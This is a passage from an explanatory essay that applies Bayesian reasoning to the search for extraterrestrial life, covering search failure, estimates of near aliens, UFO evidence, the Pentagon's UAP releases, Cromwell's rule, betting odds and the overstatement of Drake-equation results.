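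(p_indiv + (1 − p_indiv) × m)^K

If each of 100 searches has a 50% chance of failing, and a 10% chance of finding aliens when it works, the chance that all 100 find nothing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Random failures weaken the evidence from each search, but enough searches make up for this.

A systematic failure spoils every search at once. If its probability is p_syst, the chance of silence when aliens exist is

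p_syst + (1 − p_syst) × L

where L is the likelihood of silence if the searches work. More searches can push L towards zero, but they can't push the total below p_syst. If p_syst is 0.1, silence is always at least a tenth as likely with aliens as without them, so no number of failed searches can cut the odds that aliens exist more than tenfold.

The table follows someone who starts undecided and whose searches each have a detection probability of 0.5 if they work:

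| Failed searches | Credence in aliens if systematic failure is impossible | Credence in aliens if p_syst is 0.1 | Credence that the searches cannot work, supposing aliens exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.114 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.99 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.091 | practically 1 |

After ten searches have found nothing, almost all the remaining credence in aliens is in aliens that this kind of search could never find, so we would learn almost nothing from an eleventh. A different kind of search, which would not fail for the same reason, could still lower the credence a good deal if it also found nothing. Someone who worries that aliens do not use radio can learn more from a search for waste heat than from another thousand hours of listening for radio signals.

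Sandberg and colleagues describe the final posterior as "just a linear interpolation" between the prior and the posterior that ignores systematic failure. That description is exact for the likelihood, which is an average of 1 and L with weights p_syst and 1 − p_syst. The posterior is an average too, but its weights are different, because silence is itself evidence that the searches do not work. The weight on the prior rises from p_syst to

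p_syst / (p_syst + (1 − p_syst) × S)

where S is the overall probability that working searches would find nothing, taking into account that there may be no aliens.

If a person is undecided about aliens and the searches can miss them only by failing systematically, S is 0.5. The weight on systematic failure then rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the credence in aliens ends at 0.091. Using the old weight would give 0.05. For someone who started out 99% sure of aliens, the old weight would give 0.099, but the correct answer is 0.908. This is because someone that confident should conclude from the silence that the searches probably don't work.

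The correction matters less for the evidence that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. That evidence had raised the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to 99.6%. By a rough calculation, a 10% chance that we could not recognise settlers lowers the 99.6% to about 90%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 67%. This agrees with Sandberg and colleagues, who say that their conclusions hold unless systematic failure is very probable.

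### Vinding's estimate for near aliens

Hiding is most plausible for near aliens, because one group of visitors could follow one policy. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), the philosopher Magnus Vinding tries to estimate how probable near aliens are. Vinding once planned a book arguing that we would never meet intelligent aliens, and still thinks there are good reasons to doubt that we will, but no longer thinks those reasons justify more than 99.99% confidence.

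Vinding starts with a prior of 1%, the product of two guesses: a 10% chance that some advanced civilisation could have reached Earth by now if it had wanted to, and a 10% chance that such a civilisation would have a presence here. To check the second guess, Vinding estimates how likely humanity would be to send probes to other planets with life and keep them there, and again arrives at about 10%.

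One objection to the first guess is that a civilisation able to reach us should have neighbours we could see. Vinding replies that life on Earth may share an origin with life around nearby stars, in which case our neighbourhood could be inhabited even if the rest of the universe is nearly empty. He adds that visitors could have come from another galaxy. If there were one advanced civilisation in each sphere of space 300 million light-years in radius, one could have reached us already, while the light we now receive from most of the others would have left before they became visible.

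Vinding then estimates the likelihood of what we would observe in each case. If aliens are here, there is a 10% chance that they leave no trace, a 30% chance that people occasionally see them without being sure, and a 60% chance that they are clearly visible. If they are not here, there is a 98% chance of no trace of anything truly unusual and a 1.5% chance of occasional sightings of truly unusual objects, such as secret aircraft.

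If there is no trace, the posterior is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. If there are occasional sightings of truly unusual objects, it is

(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Vinding readily admits that other numbers are defensible, so it is worth seeing what happens when each guess changes by a factor of ten, or by as much as a probability allows:

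| Guess that changes | Posterior after no trace | Posterior after unusual sightings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 17% |
| Prior of 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Prior of 10% | 1.1% | 69% |
| Evidence ten times less likely if aliens are here | 0.01% | 2% |
| Evidence certain if aliens are here | 1.0% | 40% |
| Unusual sightings 0.15% likely without aliens | 0.10% | 67% |
| Unusual sightings 15% likely without aliens | 0.12% | 2% |

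A tenfold change in any factor changes the odds about tenfold, but some of the guesses could reasonably be further off than others. When we see no trace of aliens, the result depends mostly on the prior. Even if aliens were certain to hide perfectly, the posterior could not rise above Vinding's prior of 1%, whereas the prior itself could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

Vinding accepts that a prior a few orders of magnitude lower would be defensible. The Next Web's *Forget the Pentagon Report, math can tell us if aliens exist* uses a prior of about one in a billion, on the grounds that intelligent life is very rare. Even truly unusual sightings would then raise the probability to only about one in 50 million. But a prior that low is hard to defend. The model of Sandberg and colleagues gives a 48% chance that N is 1 or more, so the prior requires near-certainty that nobody could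 get here or would want to.

The 17% depends just as much on the 1.5%, and on what "truly unusual" means. Vinding's figure is for real objects with remarkable abilities, after mistakes, hoaxes and faulty sensors have been ruled out. The evidence we have consists of reports of strange things in the sky, which we would almost certainly get with or without aliens. Applying the 17% to these reports assumes that some of them are accurate, which is most of what the argument is about.

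### Why aliens might hide, and why they might do it badly

Vinding's main reason for thinking that aliens might hide is that they might be studying us. If complex life is rare, each example is valuable, especially to a civilisation that expects to meet others and wants to know what they will be like. Simulations could help, but they would be better with data from real planets. Researchers who study animals or people often try not to disturb them, and aliens might do the same. Vinding estimates a 75% chance that aliens with this motive would not be clearly visible.

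The economist Robin Hanson defends a lower prior with a more specific story. In this story, life began on some rare planet and spread to the cluster of stars in which the Sun formed. Another of those stars produced a long-lived civilisation well before ours. That civilisation chose not to expand and sent visitors here to make sure that we don't either. The visitors let people glimpse them. Hanson gives each step at least a 10% chance, given the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get at least one in 10,000. This already includes the glimpses, so the matching number from Vinding is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%, which is 30 times Hanson's minimum.

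Hanson suggests that the visitors want us to learn gradually how powerful they are, so that we eventually submit without panicking. He adds that we often can't explain what human societies do, so we should not be confident about what aliens would do. This is a good reason not to give any particular behaviour a probability near zero, but a poor reason to give one of them 10%. If we know nothing about the aliens' motives, we have to spread our credence over everything they might do, and letting people see them only at a distance for 80 years is a small part of that.

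Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the same step. He argues that anyone who can cross interstellar space could watch us with robots the size of bacteria and would have no use for large flying vehicles. Aliens who wanted to hide would succeed. Aliens who wanted to help us openly would have cured cancer, and aliens who wanted neither would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy. So he would not expect blurry objects near fighter jets, whatever the aliens wanted.

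This argument counts against sightings being aliens, but not against perfectly hidden aliens. In Vinding's terms, it challenges the 30% figure but not the 10% figure. If the 30% were really 0.3%, sightings of truly unusual objects would be five times as likely without aliens as with them, and would lower the 1% prior to 0.2%.

The usual reply is that Yudkowsky's list leaves out aliens with mixed motives. Vinding suggests that a long study might involve occasional visible experiments to see how people react, or leave traces the aliens could not avoid. They might also step in to prevent a nuclear war that would ruin the study. These possibilities make an estimate near zero unreasonable, but they do not show that it should be as high as 30%.

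Another reply is that aliens who dismantle planets would have prevented our existence, so any aliens near us must be quieter. That is correct, but it doesn't make quiet aliens much more probable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that aliens have arrived, and that 90% of arrivals would have prevented our existence. Given that we exist, any aliens here must be quiet, but the chance that there are any falls to about 0.1%.

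### The evidence that never turns up

Some sceptics grant a high prior and still think that alien aircraft are very unlikely. They point out that 80 years of reports include distant shapes and grainy videos, but no sharp close-ups, no craft that flew alongside an airliner in full view of the passengers, and no engineer's first-hand description of a captured craft's material. Each of these would be possible if aliens were here. The lack of clear evidence for Bigfoot counted more heavily against its existence once hikers carried cameras everywhere, and the same should be true of alien aircraft.

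If aliens are hiding carefully, most of their slips should be small, so most sightings should be at the edge of what people can see. This would explain why most sightings are poor, but not why none has been good. It also does not explain why sightings have stayed at that edge as cameras improved. An object that a 1970s camera could barely record should be clear in a modern one, so the aliens would have had to improve their hiding as fast as we improved our cameras.

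Additional reports add less evidence than they seem to. If one report is nine times as likely with aliens as without them, ten independent reports would favour aliens by 9¹⁰ to 1, about 3.5 billion to 1. But the reports may not be independent, because one kind of sensor fault or weather can fool many pilots. Systematic error limits positive evidence just as systematic failure limits negative evidence. If there is a 10% chance that some ordinary cause regularly produces such reports, no number of them can favour aliens by more than 10 to 1.

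Hanson thinks ordinary error cannot explain the best cases. He counts more than 100,000 reported sightings since 1940, at least a thousand of them well attested and dramatic. He says the possible explanations are mistakes, hoaxes, secret groups on Earth and secret groups from elsewhere. He gives substantial weight to the last two for at least some of the thousand. But he doubts that aliens are visiting now, according to the terms of a bet that Econlib published.

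The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson never argues against the first explanation, mistakes, which is how we usually account for witches, ghosts and Bigfoot. Hanson only asserts that most of the mistakes would have to involve gross incompetence, and advises anyone who can't see this to "pay more attention". Thorstad agrees with Hanson that hoaxes could not explain the cases without an enormous conspiracy, since the reports come from many countries, including the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But the weakness of the hoax explanation is a reason to consider mistakes more carefully.

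Hanson argues that alien visits are not an extraordinary claim in the way that ghosts are, because they break no known law of nature. He adds that courts convict people of murder on testimony, even though the prior probability that a given person murdered a given victim is about one in a million. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know that murders happen and roughly how often witnesses to them are wrong, but we know neither about alien craft.

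The number of reports matters too. With Hanson's prior of one in 10,000, the evidence must be about 10,000 times more likely with aliens than without them just to reach even odds. But a strange mistake that occurs in one report in 10,000 should turn up about ten times in 100,000 reports, so the dozen best cases are less surprising than any one of them would be alone. Thorstad's criticism holds against Hanson's conclusion, but it doesn't affect Vinding's 0.1%, which doesn't rely on sightings.

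### What the Pentagon's unresolved cases show

In February 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to release their files on UAP and extraterrestrial life. The Pentagon has published eight batches since May, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) quotes a spokesman saying that officials were working on the next.

ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) describes law enforcement officers in the western United States who independently reported strange orbs in 2023, including "orbs launching other orbs". Wehner (2026), in *Former Pentagon UFO chief disputes FBI black triangle sighting*, reports that Sean Kirkpatrick saw no evidence of anything extraterrestrial in a sighting by FBI personnel. Kirkpatrick, a former director of AARO, the Pentagon's UAP office, called the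 appeal to the witnesses' credibility "classic authority bias".

The files are also a selected sample. The Department of War's website, *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026), is for unresolved cases, and officials report the resolved ones elsewhere. "Unresolved" means that the government cannot determine what the object was, which may be because it lacks data. The collection therefore doesn't show how often strange reports turn out to be balloons.

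AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which came out in July 2026 according to DefenseScoop (2026), covers 319 reports the office received in the period to 30 May 2025. The office resolved 114, all as ordinary objects, and recommended closing three more. It archived 191 because they had too little data to analyse, judged that nine deserved further study, and merged two with existing cases. In the previous year's report, which found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology, the office had archived 444 of 757 cases, according to Brown (2026) in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*.

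The archive is hardly evidence for aliens, because it would look almost the same without them. Suppose 60% of ordinary reports have too little data to identify the object, and three of the 319 were alien craft that nobody could identify. The expected number in the archive would rise from about 191 to about 193, but the actual number could easily vary by nine either way through chance alone. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

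It is hardly evidence against aliens either, for the same reason. AARO resolved 370 cases in the period, including older ones, and none was extraordinary. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 120 reports involve alien craft, but only if investigators could identify an alien craft as easily as a balloon. If alien craft always ended up in the archive, the 370 resolved cases would put no limit on the share of reports that involve them.

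Better tools can resolve old cases. During the period, AARO began using three-dimensional modelling to recognise satellite flares, reflections of sunlight that can look like bright orbs. Analysts resolved 238 reports this way, more than half of them from earlier periods. That is a reason to expect many of the remaining cases to have ordinary explanations too, though the easiest cases tend to be solved first.

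A few reports from near sensitive sites described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but the reports included no technical data. Recording such an object with several sensors, and measuring its distance and speed, would provide much stronger evidence than hundreds more archived cases. AARO has been building sensors for this purpose.

Vinding thinks the evidence is closer to "truly unusual" sightings than to no trace, mainly because of a 2004 encounter near the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* that several Navy witnesses described. We can't tell from the Pentagon's files whether that is right, because they consist of cases nobody could resolve. We can be confident that aliens are not clearly visible. By Vinding's own guesses, this is 40% likely if they are here and about 99.5% likely if they are not, so the 1% prior that they are here falls to about 0.4%.

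## Claims of certainty and claims of near-certainty

Someone with a 0.4% credence that there are aliens near Earth has a 99.6% credence that there are none. In conversation, most people would round this up to "there are no aliens here". This is convenient, but it leaves out the speaker's admission that they might be wrong.

Denials that aliens exist form a ladder:

1. There is no evidence of aliens.
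2. There are probably no aliens.
3. There are almost certainly no aliens.
4. There are certainly no aliens.

The claim that we have found no evidence of aliens is about what people have found, so someone can accept it and still think aliens are common. The claim that there are probably no aliens requires a credence above 0.5 that there are none. "Almost certainly" has no agreed threshold, but 0.99 is a reasonable minimum. "Certainly" requires a credence of exactly 1.

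### Two ways for a claim to be strong

The ladder ranks claims by confidence, but a claim can also be stronger because it covers more. If nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues' model gives a 99.6% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The same evidence therefore supports saying that we are "almost certainly" alone in the Galaxy, but only "probably" alone in the observable universe.

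Some pairs of claims can't be ranked by strength. "There is certainly no alien in my kitchen" expresses more confidence than "there are probably no aliens in the observable universe", but it covers a much smaller region. A speaker can therefore overstate a result by claiming too much confidence, too large a region, or both.

The period matters as well as the region. "There are aliens now" is a stronger claim than "there have been aliens at some time".

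### What one counterexample refutes

Until 1938, scientists knew coelacanths, a group of fish, only from fossils and thought they had died out about 65 million years ago. Then a fisherman caught one. This proved wrong anyone who had said that coelacanths were certainly extinct. People who had said they were almost certainly extinct also had to change their minds, but the catch did not refute their claim, because they had allowed a small chance that coelacanths survived.

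The confirmed discovery of one microbe on Mars would refute "there is certainly no life beyond Earth" but not "there is almost certainly no life beyond Earth". It would count somewhat against the judgement of anyone who made the second claim, and more heavily the closer to certainty they had been. But showing that they had been unreasonable would take an argument about the evidence they had at the time.

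### Why evidence cannot change a credence of 0 or 1

Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. A credence of 0 means odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any finite ratio. A credence of 1 in a hypothesis is a credence of 0 in its denial, so it can't change either.

Suppose an object lands in a city square, thousands of people inspect it, and what they find is a million times as likely if aliens built it as if they did not. Four people who started with different credences that aliens were near Earth would end up here:

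| Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% |

The person who started at one in a billion is still doubtful, but a second piece of evidence as strong as the first would convince them. No evidence could convince the person who started at 0, who would have to explain every new finding as a hoax or a mistake. If they came across something that only aliens could have produced, they couldn't apply Bayes' rule, because it would require dividing by zero.

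The British statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the principle that probabilities of 0 and 1 should be reserved for statements that logic alone makes false or true. The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, asking its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a tiny probability even for the Moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it a probability of 0 would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

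### How much evidence each step takes

Going from 99% to 99.99% looks like a small step, less than one percentage point. Odds show it better, and logarithms of the odds better still. Yudkowsky, in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in measuring confidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds:

| Credence | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
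| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 30 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 40 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 50 |
| 100% | no finite odds | infinite |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Going from 50.2% to 50.3% takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence, while going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes 10, although the change in percentage points is smaller.

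Raising credence that something is absent from 99% to 99.99% takes 20 decibels of evidence, a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1. A failed search with a detection probability of 0.5 halves the odds that the thing exists, which is 3 decibels of evidence, so seven independent searches like this would be enough. Another seven would raise the credence to 99.9999%. No number of further searches would raise it to 100%, because that would take infinitely strong evidence.

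In practice, further searches stop adding much evidence far earlier, because a 10% chance that all the searches would miss existing aliens for a shared reason limits their combined evidence to 10 decibels. Someone who starts 99% sure that there are no aliens can then reach 99.9% by searching, but not 99.99%. To reach 99.99%, they would need to think that the chance of a shared failure was below about 1%.

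Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. This goes further than Cromwell's rule and conflicts with ordinary probability theory, in which the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 and the probability that a coin lands both heads and tails on one toss is 0. Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would have to derive some standard theorems again. He replies that real lists of outcomes are never complete, since a die might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. That is a good reason to add "something else" to the list, but the probabilities on the completed list should still add up to 1. Cromwell's rule guards against unwarranted certainty without requiring mathematicians to rederive any theorems.

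### The philosophers' version

Philosophers call a closely related principle "regularity". Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states it as "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive".

David Lewis defended regularity in 1980 as a condition of being reasonable. Someone who starts with zero credence in a possible claim, and learns only by Bayes' rule, will never believe it, whatever the evidence. Other philosophers argued from betting. A person with a credence of exactly 1 that there are no aliens should consider it fair to stake their house on this in return for nothing, because by their own credence the bet has an expected value of zero, even though they might lose the house and could not gain anything.

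Alan Hájek argues that a rational person can break the rule. Imagine a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. If each ticket had a probability of one in a billion, the first billion and one tickets would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any positive number, however small. Each ticket must therefore have a probability of zero, even though one of them will win. Some defenders of regularity answer that each ticket has an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Critics reply that for any number system extended to include infinitesimals, there is a lottery with too many tickets for it.

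Zero probabilities of this kind occur in ordinary science. The priors that Angerhausen and colleagues used for the fraction of inhabited planets spread credence smoothly over every value from 0 to 1, so each exact value has a credence of zero. Someone who starts with one of these priors can become arbitrarily confident that the fraction is tiny, but no number of lifeless planets will convince them that it is exactly 0.

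So it's too simple to say that only impossible things have a probability of zero. But the lottery doesn't justify being certain that there are no aliens. Each ticket has a probability of zero because there are infinitely many tickets and all are equally likely. "There is another civilisation in the Galaxy" has only one alternative, "there is not", and nothing forces its probability to zero. Lewis's objection to starting with a probability of zero therefore applies to it in full.

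### What "99.99%" commits a speaker to

If someone makes 10,000 claims with 99.99% confidence, about one should be false. Making that many claims would take 27 years at one a day. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 claims without a mistake, or 82 years' worth, to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is below one in 10,000.

Nobody has a record like that for claims about aliens, so the confidence has to come from reasons. Sometimes reasons are enough. Someone who knows that ten million tickets are in a lottery draw can be 99.99% sure that a given ticket will lose. But for aliens, the prior and the detection probability are both much less certain than the rules of a lottery.

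The same confidence also commits the speaker to odds of 9,999 to 1, so they should consider it fair to risk $9,999 to win $1. Pollock (2011) recommends stating odds and imagining a bet, because asking whether you could afford to lose makes wishful thinking harder. He thinks this partly works even if nobody bets any money.

In June 2023, a user of LessWrong, an online forum whose members like to reason with probabilities, offered the other members a bet. The user, RatsWrongAboutUAP, thought they were too confident that every UFO has an ordinary explanation. Those who took the bet would be paid immediately, and would pay back a much larger sum if, within five years, the forum's members came to think that some sightings probably had an extraordinary cause, such as aliens or a lost civilisation. The user paid $4,864 to nine people and then accepted only odds of 150 to 1 or longer. Yudkowsky took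 the bet at 150 to 1, putting $150,000 at risk for $1,000.

Offering 150 to 1 on a bet is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below about 0.7%, so it shows at least 99.3% confidence, but not 99.99%. A bettor may still be more confident than the odds show. One bettor put the chance that UFOs have an extraordinary cause at about one in 20,000 but offered only 50 to 1. Another thought fair odds were more than 1,000 to 1 and also offered 50 to 1, reasoning that people should not bet more than they are willing to lose.

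Long odds also have to compensate for the risk that the loser won't pay. In *Yet more UFO betting*, a later bettor on the extraordinary side would accept odds as low as 100 to 1 from someone who could prove they had the money, and 75 to 1 from someone who would give it to a third party to hold.

These bets were about what people would come to believe, not directly about aliens, but this matters less than it might seem. A person's present credence is the average of the credences they might have later, so the chance that it will ever rise above 0.5 is at most twice their present credence. Someone who is 99.99% sure that UFOs are ordinary should therefore think they have at most a one in 5,000 chance of changing their mind. In *Another UFO bet*, a bettor agreed to pay at a credence of only 0.4, which raises that maximum to one in 4,000. Both figures are far below one in 150.

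Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it easier to see disagreements. In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, Hanson puts the chance that UFOs are aliens at more than 1%, a thousand times higher than the median answer in his polls. Hanson and the median respondent could both say that UFOs are almost certainly not aliens, even though their confidence differs by about 30 decibels.

### "You cannot prove a negative"

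People sometimes defend a belief in alien visitors by saying that nobody can prove a negative. Hales (2005) points out in *You Can Prove a Negative* that this is false in elementary logic, which has valid arguments with negative conclusions. People may mean instead that no amount of observation can prove a negative beyond all doubt. However long searchers look for Bigfoot, a believer can always say it is hiding in the next stand of trees.

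Hales accepts that observation cannot prove a negative beyond all doubt, but replies that it cannot prove a positive that way either. "All swans are white" looked secure until Europeans met black swans in Australia. We expect the Sun to rise tomorrow and water to come out of the tap because this has always happened, and that reasoning might fail. A standard too strict to let us claim to know that there are no alien abductions also rules out nearly everything else we think we know. Hales concludes that negative claims are, in principle, no harder to prove than any others.

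The slogan is partly true. One good specimen would establish that Bigfoot exists, while establishing that it doesn't would mean searching every forest. But the difficulty comes from the size of the region to be searched, not from the claim being negative. It's easy to establish that there is no elephant in a room, but very hard to establish that there is no alien civilisation in the observable universe. Positive findings can also be uncertain. Astronomers still disagree about whether they have detected a molecule associated with life on the planet K2-18 b.

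Hales thinks that people repeat the slogan partly because they are disappointed that observation can't give certainty, and partly because they want to keep a belief whatever the evidence. Keeping a belief this way depends on confusing certainty with near-certainty. The believer correctly points out that "certainly no aliens" is unjustified, then treats "almost certainly no aliens" as unjustified too.

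### Retreating to a weaker claim

Speakers can also protect a claim by shifting between degrees of certainty. They assert a strong claim, defend a weaker one when somebody objects, and then go back to the strong one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose occupants lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

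Someone says that UFOs are real, meaning alien craft. When challenged, they say they only meant that pilots see objects nobody can identify, which is true. Sceptics do the same when they say we are alone and then, when challenged, say they only meant that there is no evidence of aliens. It is reasonable to withdraw a strong claim and keep a weaker one, but defending the weaker claim does not justify returning to the stronger one.

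People can claim near-certainty without noticing that they have no support for it. In NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank says that we have "no idea how likely" a technological species is to evolve on a given habitable planet. Later he says that it is "astonishingly likely" that ours is not the only advanced civilisation there has been. The first statement is true, so the second has no support.

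### "Yes, There Have Been Aliens"

Frank was discussing a calculation that he had made with the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, shortened the Drake equation by asking how many technological species have ever existed, which removes the need to know how long they last. Their equation is

A = N × f

where A is the number of technological species that have ever arisen, N is the number of planets in habitable zones, and f is the chance that such a planet ever produces one. The observable universe has about 2 × 10²² stars, and roughly one in five has a planet in its habitable zone, so N is about 4 × 10²¹. If f is 2.5 × 10⁻²², A is 1. For our Galaxy alone, the corresponding value of f is one in 60 billion.

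This supports the conditional claim that if f is well above 2.5 × 10⁻²², other technological species have almost certainly existed. Frank and Sullivan wrote that f is extremely uncertain because we have no theory to guide estimates of it and know of only one example. Astronomers have measured N, but they can learn nothing about f from it.

On 10 June 2016, the *New York Times* published an article by Frank under the headline "Yes, There Have Been Aliens". In the text, Frank dropped the earlier "if" and wrote that alien civilisations "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history", and that doubting this "borders on the irrational".

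The physicist Ted Bunn objected in *We still don’t know if there have been alien civilizations* that the article begs the question by assuming that f is not tiny to conclude that there have been aliens. Calling a tiny f absurd is not evidence against it. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly argued in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials* (2016) that f could be 0.9 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for all anyone knows, because the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction or large brains might each be extremely improbable.

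Häggström also found a mistake in the original paper. To be conservative, Frank and Sullivan set A to 0.01 instead of 1, which lowered their "pessimism line" to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. They then stated that humanity is not the only case if f is above roughly 10⁻²⁴. But if f were 10⁻²⁴, the expected number of technological species would be 0.004, and we would almost certainly be alone. Lowering A is conservative when arguing that we are alone, but it makes the claim that we are not alone too strong.

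Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to supply the missing evidence by counting humanity as a data point. If n is the expected number of civilisations now in the observable universe, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−n). This chance is 5% when n is 0.051, so they treat that value as a lower limit at 95% confidence. They then reran the model of Sandberg and colleagues. They report that removing every value of n below the limit raised the chance that n is above 1 from 74% in their rerun to 97.6%.

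That 97.6% is not the chance that other civilisations exist. Even if n is 1, Baak and Snoek calculate only a 42% chance that there is another. Removing values outright also gives them a credence of 0, which a 95% limit does not justify. By a rough calculation, though, a proper Bayesian update would favour large n at least as much as removing them does.

The selection effect is the weak point in Baak and Snoek's argument. The whole universe may be so much larger than the part we can see that somebody would exist somewhere even if n were one in a billion, and they would always find at least one civilisation, their own, in the part they could see. Baak and Snoek reject the selection effect for Whitmire's reasons, so their result depends on whether those reasons are sound.

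### "Quite likely alone"

Press reports overstated Sandberg and colleagues' work in the other direction. The researchers wrote that their conclusion "does not mean that we *are* alone", only that being alone is plausible and should not surprise us. Kelleher (2018), in *We May Be All Alone in the Known Universe*, told *Fortune* readers that humans are "quite likely" alone in the observable universe.

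The model's highest probability that we are alone, 85%, would justify calling it "quite likely", but that figure relies on the absence of alien settlers as evidence. The evidence from listening to nearby stars leaves the probability at 39% to 42%, which is too low to justify believing that we are alone, but high enough that it should not surprise us if we are.

The paper is partly responsible. It concludes that aliens are "probably extremely far away" and quite possibly beyond the reach of any observation, and Sandberg told another outlet that there was a "fairly high likelihood" that we are alone. Kelleher's headline, with its "may be", was more accurate than his opening, and he quoted the paper's caution further down. Elon Musk, whose reaction he reported, was more careful still, writing that nobody knows whether we are the only civilisation, but that any chance that we are is a reason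 to spread life beyond Earth.

### The 5,000-year limit

In Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, two physicists in Tehran ask how long civilisations could last if the Galaxy seems empty. They write the expected number of civilisations now in the Galaxy as

N = (number of Earth-like habitable planets) × f × L / (5 billion years)

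where f is the chance that such a planet produces a technological civilisation, L is how long the civilisation lasts, and 5 billion years is roughly how long the planet can support life. They take a million planets and set f to 1, so that every one of them produces a civilisation. If we are the only one now, N should be no more than about 1, and L can then be no more than about 5,000 years.

They call this an upper limit under their most optimistic assumptions about life, and "constraints rather than predictions". The limit changes a great deal when the assumptions do. They consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, and their formula gives these upper limits on L:

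| Chance that a planet produces technology (f) | 100,000 planets | 1 million planets | 10 million planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 years | 5,000 years | 500 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5 million years | 500,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 1 in a million | no limit | no limit | 500 million years |

"No limit" means civilisations could last as long as their planets stay habitable. Nobody knows enough about f to conclude from the silence alone that civilisations are short-lived.

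Even with f at 1, the 5,000-year figure is hard to defend. It assumes that we would know about any other civilisation in the Galaxy, but searches so far would have missed most of them. Rahvar and Rouhani themselves say that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years are "fully consistent" with the silence, because civilisations that last no longer than that could exist at the same time and never find each other. By their reasoning, the silence is hard to explain only if civilisations last longer than about 100,000 years.

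Gizmodo's *Astronomers Estimated the Lifespan of Alien Civilizations* reported that the two physicists "estimate" that advanced civilisations last no longer than roughly 5,000 years, then put their lifetimes at "around" 5,000 years. It left out the condition that intelligence is common and presented an upper limit as an estimate of the lifetime itself. It also suggested that our own doom is approaching. Universe Today's *How Long Do Civilisations Last?* kept the condition and quoted the warning that these are not predictions, but ended by saying that the universe appears to impose "a strict limit" on how long intelligence lasts.

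Dropping the "if" also leaves out half of the result. "If intelligence is common, civilisations are short-lived" is logically the same as "if civilisations are long-lived, intelligence is rare". Someone who accepts it with 90% confidence, but has only 20% credence that intelligence is common, ends up with 18% credence that intelligence is common and civilisations are short-lived. They have 80% credence that intelligence is rare, in which case the conditional puts no limit on how long civilisations last.

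## Whether to keep looking: expected value when success is unlikely

Someone who sees a small furry animal at dusk, and is 70% sure it is a rabbit and 30% sure it is a skunk, should believe it is probably a rabbit but still shouldn't pick it up. Similarly, a person can be 99% sure there is nothing to find and still have a good reason to look, because the decision also depends on what a find would be worth and what the search would cost.

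### The case for listening in 1959

In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959) proposed pointing radio telescopes at nearby stars like the Sun and listening near 1,420 MHz, where hydrogen emits radio waves, because astronomers on any planet would know that frequency. They admitted that they could not estimate the chance of success, since no theory could predict how often planets, life or scientific societies arise, but concluded that "if we never search, the chance of success is zero."

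That sentence is true, but it is equally true of searching for unicorns. Their stronger points were that alien signals would be consistent with everything scientists knew, that existing equipment could detect them, and that a detection would matter enormously. Together these claims suggest that a search has some real chance of finding something valuable. They do not show that the search is worth its cost, which the two physicists did not estimate.

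They were also more optimistic than their evidence allowed. They thought that Mars "very probably" had life. They also argued that nobody could rule out very long-lived scientific societies, and concluded that such societies exist near some stars like the Sun, when their argument justified only giving the idea some credence.

Morrison later recalled that he and Cocconi knew the proposal was improbable but thought the argument deserved serious attention. Cocconi wrote to Bernard Lovell to ask for time on the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England. Lovell was intensely sceptical, which he later regretted.

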